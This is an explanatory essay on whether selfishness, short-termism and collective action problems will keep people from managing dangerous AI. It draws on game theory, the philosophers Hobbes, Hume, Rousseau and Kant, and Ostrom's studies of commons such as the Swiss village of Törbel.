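# Human nature and collective action as limits on managing dangerous AI

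## The argument that people cannot manage a dangerous technology

Pessimism about dangerous technology is the view that people will fail to keep a powerful invention from doing great harm, even when they can see the harm coming. It rests on a claim about human nature, that people are selfish and short-sighted, and a claim about collective action, that parties who decide separately will often bring about something none of them wanted. People have taken this view of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Many now take it of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and conclude that laws, treaties and good intentions will do little to steer it.

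The biologist Edward O. Wilson gave a well-known short version of this argument in September 2009, when he appeared at Harvard with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* (2009), Wilson said that the real problem was a combination of "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", and that it was approaching a point of crisis. People usually quote this line without the start of his answer, "Yes, if we are honest and smart."

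Wilson put emotions and institutions side by side, and a good deal depends on which of them does the damage. Written out as an argument, the pessimist's case looks something like this:

1. People are selfish, or loyal only to their own group.
2. People give near benefits more weight than later harms.
3. Large numbers of people cannot coordinate, even on what would benefit them all.
4. Under competition, whoever takes more care than the others loses by it.
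5. Therefore, people will not manage dangerous AI.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises. They describe obstacles, but failure is certain only if no institution, agreement or change of heart could overcome them. The first premise also conflates selfishness with tribalism, even though a selfish person won't make sacrifices for anyone and a tribal person may die for the group. Tribal loyalty can therefore make cooperation easier within a country or company and harder between countries or companies.

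### When separate choices add up to a bad result

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Suppose ten people each have 10 coins and can put them into a common pot, which is then tripled and divided equally among the ten. If everyone pays in, each ends up with 30. But each person gets back only 3 coins from the 10 they put in, so someone who keeps their coins while the other nine pay in ends up with 37. That person is a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. If all ten reason this way, the pot stays empty and each is left with 10.

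The empty pot is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can persist even when it makes everyone in it miserable.

With two players, the same structure gives the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gets a higher payoff by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001). Ann's payoff comes first in each cell and Ben's second.

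| | Ben cooperates | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann refuses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 4 by refusing and 3 by cooperating. If Ben refuses, she gets 2 by refusing and 1 by cooperating. Refusing is better for her whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him, so they both refuse and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't help unless breaking the promise would leave them worse off than keeping it.

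In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by refusing if the other refuses. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need each other to catch a deer, though any of them could catch a hare alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and everyone prefers the first. Ann has no temptation to betray Ben and worries only that he won't turn up. Hare is worth 3 to her for certain, and stag is worth 4 multiplied by the chance that Ben hunts stag too, so she should hunt stag only if she trusts him enough to put that chance above three quarters. At even odds, stag is worth only 2 to her, so she hunts hare.

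Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average, and that players choose between always refusing and a "trigger" strategy of cooperating until the other refuses, then refusing for good. Two trigger players expect 7.5 points each. Someone who always refuses against a trigger player expects 7, from 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one. Two players who always refuse expect 5 each, and a trigger player who meets one expects 4. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself. Hobbes and Hume had made this argument informally. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the expected later rounds no longer outweigh the immediate gain from refusing, and the original dilemma returns. Even above one half, each player has to believe that the other will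 think ahead.

### Good people who fail and selfish people who succeed

The prisoner's dilemma in the table above is partly a result of selfishness. If Ann and Ben cared enough about each other to count the other's points as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to each of them, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual refusal 4. Ann would then do better by cooperating whatever Ben did, and the same is true of Ben, so there would be no dilemma.

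But the numbers in such a table stand for whatever the players care about, which need not be their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that when members of a group rationally pursue any goals, each may achieve less than if they had not. Two AI laboratory heads might want nothing except public safety, but each be convinced that the other's laboratory is more reckless. Each would most like to lead while the other holds back, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and would least like to hold back while the reckless rival leads. These preferences form a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Disagreement about who can be trusted with the lead is enough to create the dilemma. If they agreed on that as well as on the goal, they would rank every outcome the same way and would not face a dilemma.

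The stag hunt is awkward for the opposite reason. Two hunters who care nothing for each other will hunt the stag together if each thinks the other is likely enough to show up. Kind hunters may still settle for hares if they lack that trust. If each counts the other's points as their own, they value the shared stag at 8, two hares at 6, and one hare with one empty-handed stag hunter at 3. If Ann expects Ben to hunt hare, her best choice is still to do the same. Character is one factor among others here, because kindness lowers how likely Ben must be to hunt stag before Ann does better by joining him, from 75 per cent to 37.5 per cent.

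The number of hunters also matters. Suppose the hunt needs everybody, the payoffs stay the same, and each partner independently keeps to the post 95 per cent of the time. With one partner, the stag is an easy choice. With six, the chance that all of them hold is about 74 per cent, and a selfish hunter should take the hare, even though each partner is as reliable as before. This is the most defensible form of the premise about large numbers, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a single absence ruins the hunt. Some tasks need only a few volunteers, and extra people help with those.

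Changing how people interact can also change the result, even if their motives stay the same. Skyrms describes models in which people meet at random, copy whoever is doing best and occasionally make mistakes. The population ends up hunting hare, rather than cooperating to hunt stag, nearly all the time. When he and Robin Pemantle let the players learn whom to meet, stag hunters found one another and prospered. If players learned this quickly relative to how fast they copied one another, the hare hunters gradually switched to hunting stag. These models of small groups playing a simple game are weak evidence about companies or governments, but they are good evidence that "cooperation fails" is an incomplete claim unless we know who can choose to deal with whom.

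A free rider takes a benefit and leaves the others somewhat poorer. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, drew attention to the "foul dealer", whose refusal to cooperate leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His example is disarmament, where one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate everyone who gave theirs up. People who think of advanced AI as a source of decisive power see slowing its development the same way, so a little cheating worries them more than it would in a scheme for clean air.

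### Later harms and present costs

Short-termism means giving near benefits more weight than later harms. Economists describe its ordinary form with a discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, a loss of 100 in thirty years counts today as 100 ÷ 1.05³⁰, or about 23, so a decision-maker using that rate won't pay 30 now to prevent it. At 1 per cent, the same loss counts as 74, and paying 30 is worthwhile. A positive rate can be reasonable, since a firm may have a better use for the money, but it makes distant catastrophes look small.

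Present bias is an extra discount, separate from ordinary discounting, on everything that isn't happening now. Suppose a precaution costs 60 and prevents a loss of 100 one year later, and a person counts all later costs and benefits at half their value. If we leave out ordinary discounting, the person asked a year in advance compares a cost of 30 with a loss of 50 and resolves to act. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and counts as the full 60, but the loss still counts as 50, so the person puts the precaution off and resolves just as sincerely to act next year. Someone with a steady discount rate doesn't reverse a plan merely because the date has arrived.

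Harm can accumulate without either sort of impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person wired to a device that delivers electric current. Every day for ten years, the person may turn the current up one setting, an increase too small to feel, and collect a thousand dollars. Each increase seems worth taking, but at the end the person would give up all the money to return to the start. A series of machines, each slightly more capable and slightly less controllable than the last, could follow the same pattern, but only if each step were too small to notice.

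Finally, short-termism can come from election and reporting schedules. A minister who faces an election in two years, or a manager who reports every quarter, may be very patient in private and still choose as if the far future hardly counted, because a successor will get the credit for anything that goes well then.

### The person, the state and the system of states

Competitive pressure is the loss a party expects if it is more careful than its rivals. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even a company that isn't greedy has reason to care, because a firm that keeps losing customers eventually closes and can no longer act cautiously. The pressure depends on the loss the company expects, so it can affect the company even when its rivals are making no progress.

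This is an explanation by structure, which traces a failure to the incentives and institutions around people, whatever their motives. An explanation by disposition traces it to people's motives or minds. *Man, the State, and War*, by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959), sorts theories of war along these lines into three levels, or "images": the person, the state and the system of states. In theories at the first level, wars come from people's selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity, and the remedy is to improve or enlighten them. At the second, wars come from how states are governed, and the remedy is better government. At the third, they come from the absence of any authority above the states, so each must defend itself, and improving people or governments one at a time won't be enough.

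Waltz's main objection to blaming human nature for war was that it had been the same in 1910, when Europe was at peace, as in 1914, so it couldn't explain why war broke out. The objection is sound, but it doesn't answer Wilson, who complained that human emotions had stayed the same while technology had changed. Emotions that did limited harm when people had spears may do far more when people have stronger technology. Waltz's point does show that no one can predict from human nature alone which dangers people will handle.

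Waltz sharpened the structural side of his argument in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), where he argued that a state of war would exist even among states that wanted only to be safe. One country arms to defend itself, and its neighbour sees a threat and arms in reply, which confirms the first country's fears. He compared states to firms in a market, which must adjust to their competitors to survive. He thought structure explains why wars keep recurring, while the causes of any particular war lie in the characters and circumstances of the moment. He also thought the type of structure mattered, and that two great powers would manage dangers better than five because each would know who had to respond.

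The pessimist's premises fall on different levels of this scheme. Selfishness and present bias belong to the person, electoral deadlines to the state, and competitive pressure to the system. Coordination failure can arise at any level. Problems at different levels need different remedies. Teaching ethics to the heads of competing laboratories will achieve little if any laboratory that slows down goes out of business. An agreement that provides for inspectors may not hold if the leaders want to win whatever the consequences.

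### Why AI raises the question now, and what could answer it

A small number of rival companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and no common authority governs the two countries that lead the field, the United States and China. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, concludes that making each AI system reliable is not enough, because developers and nations that act rationally can jointly produce outcomes none of them wants. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a paper he wrote with Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville (2021) distinguishes matters where interests mostly align, such as common platforms, from races, where they diverge. He warns that the institutions people build now may have long-lasting effects.

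The most useful evidence for separating the effects of disposition and structure comes from cases where only one of them varies. If the same people behave well under one set of rules and badly under another, the rules explain much of the difference, whereas character or culture explains much of it when people in identical situations behave very differently.

A revealing test of selfishness is whether people will give something up to help strangers when no one is watching and they can expect nothing in return. If people are selfish, most should refuse, so steady cooperation would count against the premise. Group loyalty needs a separate test that compares how the same people treat insiders and outsiders.

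A government may neglect a distant danger because its members are impatient or because they face an election soon, so evidence of short-termism is easy to misread. The election is the cause if a longer term of office changes the decision, whereas impatience is the cause if people neglect dangers they will live to suffer even when they face no deadline.

The premise about large numbers of people is false if it means that they never coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists among the open questions of political science why public goods are stably produced in some cases despite the incentives to free ride. People still dispute whether the conditions behind those successes hold for AI. Repeated failure to coordinate among parties who understood the problem and could check on one another would support the pessimist's view.

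The premise about competition gains support if careful parties lost ground to careless ones, or became less careful as rivals drew near. It loses support if being careful turned out to put parties at little disadvantage. Competitive pressure couldn't excuse a party that rushed ahead with no rival close, and the explanation would have to be what its leaders wanted or believed.

The conclusion can also be false even if people are selfish, short-sighted and competitive. If they have held back a technology that was dangerous, feasible and tempting, then people with these traits can sometimes do it. Such a case is stronger evidence the more tempting the technology was, because it is easy to give up something that few people wanted.

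## Hobbes, Hume, Rousseau and Kant on why people fail to act together

Philosophers were asking long before game theory why people so often fail to make peace or complete a common project when all of them would gain from it. Their answers still matter because each implies a different remedy.

### Distrust among equals

In *The Leviathan*, written just after the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes asked what life would be like if nobody had the power to keep everyone else in order. He started from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, either by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in judgement, and his half-joking evidence was that everyone seems content with their own share of it.

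Hobbes thought equality of ability leads to conflict because when two people want something they can't both have, each has grounds to hope he will get it. Someone who plants a field and builds a house can expect a group to come and take both, and perhaps his life, and that group will then be in the same danger from the next one. Hobbes thought the most reasonable way to be safe in this position is "anticipation", which means overpowering other people before they attack, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. A person far stronger than everyone else would have less reason to do this, since he would already be safe.

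Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (he called it "diffidence") makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack over trifles, such as a smile or a difference of opinion taken as a slight. Hobbes thought people are at war for as long as each knows that the others are ready to fight, even on days when nobody does, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not just a shower or two. Nobody farms, builds or trades in such conditions, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

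Hobbes had a low opinion of human beings in some ways. He pointed out that readers who lock their doors at night already share his opinion of their neighbours, but he denied that either he or they were accusing human nature. His argument also doesn't need many bad people. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be glad to live quietly, but they can't survive for long by defence alone, so they have to expand too.

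Philosophers still disagree about which game best models Hobbes's state of nature. John Rawls and David Gauthier treated it as a prisoner's dilemma. Alexander Schaefer and Jin-yeong Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that in a prisoner's dilemma everyone would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live at peace with him, whereas Hobbes's quiet people prefer peace and attack only out of fear. Michael Moehler, in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009), proposes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. But peace is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt, and people who can talk to each other or act in turn have a fair chance of reaching it, so Hobbes would have no reason to think war inevitable. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, people care to different degrees about having more than others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. Trust then unravels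 until attacking is everyone's best choice, even if the population contains no born conquerors.

A cruder example shows how distrust can spread. Suppose one person in a group of a hundred attacks whatever the others do. A second attacks if she expects one attacker, a third if he expects two, and so on up to the hundredth, who attacks only if he expects ninety-nine. If they all know this about one another, all hundred attack. Now suppose the second person attacks only if she expects two attackers. The group is almost identical, but the chain can now stop at the first person, and the other ninety-nine can live in peace.

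Hobbes's explanation is mostly structural, but it also needs some bad character, or at least the suspicion of it. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* describes his theory as one of the first structural accounts of human relations, in which even inherently ethical people would soon turn into brutes without an authority over them. The claim about ethical people goes too far, because if everyone were ethical and everyone knew it, nobody would have cause for fear and the chain would never start.

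### Promises, and people who break them when it pays

The obvious way out is an agreement. Hobbes thought it rational for people to give up their freedom to do whatever they liked, but only if others were willing to do the same, since anyone who gave it up alone would make himself prey. But whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow, so he "does but betray himself to his enemy". When two people make such an agreement with nobody to enforce it, any reasonable suspicion that the other won't perform makes it void. Hobbes added that the suspicion has to rest on something that came up after the agreement, because a fear that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse him from performing.

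Hobbes thought only two things might hold people to their word: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in not needing to break it. He thought such pride was too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power.

In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him, especially if the gain is large enough to put him beyond other people's power. Hobbes replies that a gamble can be foolish even if it succeeds. He argues that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that people will accept a known cheat as an ally only by mistake, which the Foole can't count on.

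This answer works well against a cheat who will probably get caught and will still need friends afterwards. It is weaker against one who cheats in secret, and weaker still when the prize is so large that the winner no longer needs allies. Hobbes did consider a man who breaks his word to seize a throne. He said that nobody could reasonably expect to succeed and that success would teach others to try the same. The first claim depends on the odds of success, which a new technology can change.

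Frank Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, grants that the reply looks wrong as it stands, but thinks it makes sense as an unfinished argument that binding oneself is prudent. Someone who decides case by case whether to keep a promise is a poor partner, so it can be in a person's interest to become someone who doesn't. Moehler defends Hobbes's harsher conclusion that once a society exists, its ruler must always punish the Foole, if necessary by expulsion or death.

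Hobbes's remedy was a common power strong enough to make people keep their agreements, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Everyone authorises one man, or one assembly, to act for them all, on condition that everyone else does the same. Hobbes thought anything less would fail. An alliance formed for a single war falls apart afterwards, when its members no longer agree on who the enemy is. A small group is not safe either, because a few extra fighters are enough to decide a battle, which encourages enemies to attack. He granted that bees and ants live together without a government, but said they don't compete for honours or think they could manage the group's affairs better than the others.

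Hobbes noticed that rulers themselves have no common power over them. He compared kings to gladiators facing each other, since they keep forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. He called this a posture of war, but thought it brought less misery than war between individuals, because the kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". People can plough and trade behind a fortress, whereas someone living alone can't guard a field and plough it at the same time. He therefore saw no need for a ruler over the rulers. But his reason depends on weapons that leave life behind the frontier more or less intact, so it wouldn't apply to a technology that could ruin ordinary life on both sides.

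### Two neighbours and a thousand

David Hume, in *Of the origin of government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, asked why people break the rules that keep society orderly when everyone gains enormously from that order and nearly everyone knows it. He answered that people respond more to how vividly something strikes them than to what it is worth, and things close in space or time strike them most vividly. They will take a trivial advantage today over the order they depend on, even while knowing that the order is worth more.

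Hume argues that the weakness spreads from one person to the next. When someone cheats, his neighbours are tempted to copy him. They also have a new reason to cheat, because anyone who stays honest among cheats is the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity. Hume starts from impatience, but he ends up close to Hobbes's explanation, which is distrust.

Hume thought people could overcome this bias by binding themselves in advance, because it disappears when everything is far away. When he thinks about something he will do in a year, he always resolves on the greater good, and he wavers only as the day approaches. So people who prefer a near good to a greater distant one can still agree to a remedy, if they do so while both goods are far away. The person in the earlier example, who a year ahead weighs a cost of 30 against a loss of 50, would at that point pay up to 20 to anyone who could make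 him take the precaution when the time came.

Hume thought people could change their situation but not their nature. He argued that no society can make obeying the rules everyone's most immediate interest, but it can do so for a few people, the magistrates. They are content with their position and have no stake in most private quarrels, so they benefit immediately from enforcing the rules on everyone else.

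Hume argued that magistrates also get people to carry out projects they would never manage by themselves. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily learn what the other is thinking and sees that the project will stop if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not do the same. They would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan, and even more to carry it out, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

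Large numbers make cooperation harder here for a different reason than in the earlier stag hunt, where the absence of any one of six partners could ruin the hunt. When a thousand people are needed to drain a meadow, one absence makes hardly any difference, so each person is tempted to free ride. More reliable partners would save the hunt, but draining the meadow requires someone who can penalize shirkers.

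The weak point in Hume's remedy is the magistrate, because Hume assumed that rulers are satisfied with what they have and mostly indifferent to the matters they decide. A minister who needs votes, or whose country hopes to grow rich from what he regulates, has a near interest of his own, which may well conflict with enforcing the rules.

Hume also denied that people always need a government. He argued that where people own little, there is little worth stealing, and he cited American peoples who lived peacefully among themselves with no ruler except a captain in wartime. Hobbes had cited America as a place where people still lived in his state of war. Neither man had been there, so their claims are weak evidence. But Hume's view can be tested, because it implies that the need for government should grow with the amount people have to fight over.

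### Vices that people learn from one another

In *A Dissertation on the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that Hobbes and other philosophers who claimed to describe human beings before society had given them greed, pride and other passions that only society produces. He imagined that the earliest humans lived scattered and alone, found food easily and rarely met. They wanted to stay alive and disliked seeing another creature suffer. Because they never compared themselves with anyone, they had no idea of contempt, so they saw an injury as a misfortune rather than an insult and had no reason to seek revenge.

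In Rousseau's account, egoism, the wish to count for more than other people, began when people started living together. They settled in huts, gathered round a large tree to sing and dance, and began to notice who danced best. Vanity and envy followed. Farming and metalwork then made people depend on one another's labour and divided the land into property. Once all the land was owned, one person could gain only at another's expense. The war Hobbes described broke out only after society had begun.

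The stag hunt belongs to an early stage of this history, when people sometimes joined forces for a task but made no lasting commitments. To catch a deer, every hunter had to stay at his post. If a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it and cared very little that his companions lost their deer. Rousseau's hunter doesn't doubt the others, although game theorists treat the story as one about trust. He hardly thinks about the future. If he counts the stag at half its value because it will come later, its 4 points in the earlier table become 2, less than the hare's 3, so he takes the hare however much he trusts his partners. To stay at his post, he needs foresight or affection, which Rousseau thought people acquired, along with envy, by settling down together.

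Rousseau was suspicious of Hobbes's solution as well. He imagined the rich, who had the most to lose from constant fighting, proposing that everyone unite under one supreme power to protect the weak. Everyone agreed, and the resulting laws made the existing division of property permanent. Most people could see the advantages of government but lacked the experience to foresee its dangers, and those best able to foresee them expected to profit.

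Separate states then faced one another as individuals had before, and Rousseau thought the results were worse. Hobbes had found the rivalry of kings bearable, but Rousseau answered that armies committed more murders in one day's fighting than people had committed over whole ages in the state of nature. He had no figures for either, and he admitted that his whole history was conjecture. But his objection to Hobbes doesn't depend on that history, because nobody can learn how people would behave without competition by watching people who grew up with it.

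Even if society made people vain and competitive, as Rousseau argued, they are vain and competitive now, and new rules won't change them quickly. He didn't think they could return to an earlier way of life, and in *The Social Contract* (1762) he looked for a remedy in laws that citizens make for themselves.

### A state for devils

Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), agreed with Hobbes that the natural condition of people living side by side is war, or at least the constant threat of it. He argued that they therefore have to establish peace, and he disagreed with those who thought only good people could do so.

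Kant argued that even a nation of devils could found a state, provided they were intelligent. Many of his contemporaries said that a republic, with free citizens living under common laws, would need a population of angels. Each devil wants general laws because they protect him, but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. So they need a constitution that sets these selfish inclinations against one another. Any devil who tries to cheat then runs into others who have their own reasons to stop him, and in public they all behave as if they had no bad intentions. Kant thought that good morals resulted from a good constitution.

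This is a powerful reply to anyone who thinks selfishness alone dooms people to failure, but it shows at most that a solution exists, not that the devils can reach it. Someone has to draw up the constitution and hold power while it takes effect, and that person is also a devil. Kant conceded that in practice a lawful state begins with force, and that a person who has power won't let the people dictate laws to him. His solution relied partly on danger, since a people with a threatening neighbour must organise itself into a state or lose.

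States have no common power above them to make them behave. Kant thought that reason called for a world republic, but that states didn't want one, and that the best available substitute was a growing league that would always be in danger of breaking up. In the meantime, he argued, each state's standing army would threaten its neighbours, who would enlarge theirs, until peace cost more than a short war and some state attacked to be rid of the expense. He added that a large treasury would also provoke an early attack if rivals could easily find out how large it was. If he was right, openness can sometimes provoke rivals instead of calming them.

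Part of Kant's remedy was to let the citizens of each state decide whether it goes to war. They are likely to hesitate, because they will have to do the fighting, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch can start a war casually because he gives up none of his banquets or hunting.

Self-styled practical men predict from human nature that people will never do what peace requires. Kant warned that this theory might itself produce the evil it predicts. He is right about stag hunts, where a pessimistic prediction can destroy the trust that cooperation needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the prediction does no extra damage, since the players would have refused to cooperate anyway.

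### Good nature, bad nature or none

Chinese philosophers debated the same question some two thousand years before Hobbes. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, held that human nature is good. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity before thinking of reward or reputation. He compared a bad person to a mountain that axes and cattle have stripped bare, where a visitor might wrongly suppose that trees had never grown. Xunzi, in the following century, held that human nature is bad and that goodness takes deliberate effort, just as crooked wood needs steaming and pressing to become straight. He argued that people fight and end up poor if nothing limits how they pursue their desires, which is why the ancient kings created rituals and rules of conduct. Both philosophers thought that almost anyone could become good, but Mencius told rulers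 to give people a secure livelihood first, while Xunzi relied more on teachers and rules. Unlike Kant, neither would have been satisfied with institutions that restrained bad people without making them better.

All these writers assume that there is a human nature, which some philosophers deny. Karl Marx wrote in 1845 that the human essence is the ensemble of social relations. Jean-Paul Sartre argued a century later that people exist first and then make themselves what they are. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in the 1980s that a species is a changing population whose members vary, so humans need not all share a trait that makes them human. If any of them is right, "people are selfish" can't be a permanent law about the species. A pessimist could still be right, though, if the people who end up in charge of dangerous technologies in existing societies were selfish often enough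 to cause a disaster. The objection does more to weaken the inference that people will always do what they have always done.

### A few rivals with a dangerous technology

Suppose three or four developers are working on a technology that could do enormous harm. They are about equally far along, and nobody has authority over all of them.

Hobbes would expect AI developers to race, even if most of them would rather not. A developer that would settle for a modest share of the market can't safely stop, because one of the others may want all of it. They may sign agreements, but these will collapse as soon as one developer has good reason to suspect another. The pressure should ease if one developer gets so far ahead that no rival can threaten it, or if some government becomes able to punish them all.

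Hume's account offers some hope because there are so few developers. Three or four are much closer to his two neighbours than to his thousand. They can learn one another's intentions, and each can see that the agreement will collapse if it defects. But holding back costs money now, while the harm comes later, so Hume would expect them to promise readily to stop at some distant level of danger, then find reasons to raise that level as they approach it. An accident that made the harm vivid should make them more careful, even if it taught them nothing new.

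In Rousseau's account, it matters what kind of people the race has attracted and trained. Developers who have spent their careers competing to be first may keep racing even when they have plenty of money and nothing to fear, whereas Hobbes's cautious developer would stop. If the leading developers asked for common rules, Rousseau would ask whether the rules made their lead permanent. Kant would expect even ruthless developers to see the use of a law that bound them all, since each would gain from the limits on the others. If the developers were in different countries, he would expect at best a fragile league between those countries.

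A broken promise would fit all four accounts, so changing one condition at a time would be a better test of which is right. Cutting the number of rivals from twenty to two should help a good deal if Hume is right, but much less if Hobbes is, because two equals can frighten each other as badly as twenty can, and a small advantage may decide the contest. Letting rivals inspect one another's work, with no power to punish, should calm those who race out of distrust. It would do little for those who want the prize or the glory, and they might use what they learn to judge when to hurry. Putting new people in charge under the same rules should change little if Hobbes, Hume or Kant is right, but it could change a great deal if Rousseau is, provided the newcomers learned their habits somewhere less competitive.

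## Shared pastures and cooperation experiments: what people do

Hume doubted that a thousand people could drain a meadow together, and in the twentieth century social scientists turned doubts like his into general theories. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will free ride unless their group is quite small or something forces or specially rewards them to contribute. This contradicted the common assumption that people who share an interest will naturally act on it.

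Suppose a project costs 100 and produces benefits worth 1,000, which the members of a group share equally. In a group of five, each member gets 200, so any one of them would gain even by paying the full cost alone. In a group of a thousand, each gets only 1, so nobody will pay 100. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 0.10 for a benefit of 1. But if the project shrinks in proportion to what people withhold, a member who keeps his 0.10 loses only 0.001 in benefits, so he is better off keeping it.

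In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom points out that Olson left open whether groups of intermediate size would provide shared benefits. He defined "intermediate" by how noticeable each member's actions were to the others, rather than by head count. People often overstate his claim by citing him as proof that only tiny groups cooperate.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. If an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner and does 15 worth of damage to grass that ten herdsmen share, the owner bears only 1.5 of the damage and gains 8.5, while the group loses 5. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin allowed that the arrangement might work for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept people and cattle scarce. Overgrazing begins when life becomes safe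 enough for their numbers to grow, much as the old emotions Wilson describes become dangerous when technology becomes powerful.

Hardin saw only two ways to prevent overgrazing, private ownership and state control. Ostrom tested the second with a small model. Two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. If an authority fines every overgrazer 2, both do better to limit their herds. But suppose it catches only 70 per cent of overgrazers and mistakenly fines 30 per cent of the herders who kept to the limit. A herder whose neighbour keeps to the limit then expects 9.4 from doing the same and 9.6 from overgrazing, so overgrazing is again the better choice. For a fine of 2 to deter overgrazing, the authority has to fine overgrazers at least 50 percentage points more often than herders who kept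 to the limit. Even a powerful state therefore needs good information about who is overgrazing.

### How a Swiss village kept its pasture

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied it in the 1970s, and Tobias Haller and colleagues say his book had a major impact on the debate around Ostrom's book. The villagers own their gardens, grain plots and hay meadows privately, but own the high summer pastures, forests and paths in common. Their written records of who may use what go back to 1224.

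In 1483 the residents of Törbel founded an association to regulate the common land. Under its articles, an outsider who bought a field there gained no right to the pasture or the timber, and the existing members decided whether to admit him. A rule of 1517 barred members from sending more cows up in summer than they could feed through the winter. Winter hay came mostly from private meadows, so a villager couldn't claim more of the shared grass just by buying cows in the spring.

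A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the money. This gave the official the immediate interest in enforcing the rules that Hume had wanted magistrates to have. Cheating was also hard to hide, because herdsmen looked after all the cows together and the village counted them as soon as they went up to the pasture. The count determined each family's share of the summer's cheese, so an owner who concealed a cow would have lost that cow's share.

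The villagers also had a good system for sharing timber. A forester marked the trees that were ready to cut. Households formed teams, divided the work and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery then assigned each household a stack. Because nobody knew who would get which stack, nobody had a reason to make one bigger than the rest.

Netting found that Törbel's land had stayed productive for centuries, but the rules were only part of the reason. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, celibacy and emigration also limited the population, and emigration shifted some of the pressure on the village's pasture elsewhere.

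Rules like these also survived a fair amount of rule-breaking. In the Japanese mountain villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, guards patrolled the common land on horseback and could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught there out of season. One guard found thirty intruders, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable plots. They thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save the crop. The village fined them but let them pay by giving money to the local school.

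Ostrom compared cases like these with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The specific rules differed from place to place, so she looked for broader features that the lasting systems shared and arrived at eight "design principles":

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions and connect what people take with what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
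4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments let the users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each of which runs its own affairs.

She argues that these features work because people in such places are willing to promise roughly "I will if you will", and that promise is safe only for someone who can find out whether the others are keeping theirs. So watching the neighbours is worth some trouble even when nobody is caught, because it shows that they can be trusted. Paying a small fine similarly reassures a farmer that other cheats will probably get caught too.

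The trigger strategy described earlier, in which one refusal ends cooperation for good, makes no allowance for lapses. Ostrom and her colleagues later studied dozens of fisheries and irrigation systems and found none where the users relied on it. In a bad drought, some desperate farmer will always steal water, and a village that abandoned cooperation at the first theft would not have survived many dry summers.

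The Spanish systems are also evidence against the view that large numbers of people can't cooperate. Two of them had more than 13,000 irrigators each. Farmers who shared a small canal organised themselves first, and the larger bodies grew out of these groups, so thousands of strangers never had to reach agreement from scratch.

### Commons that failed

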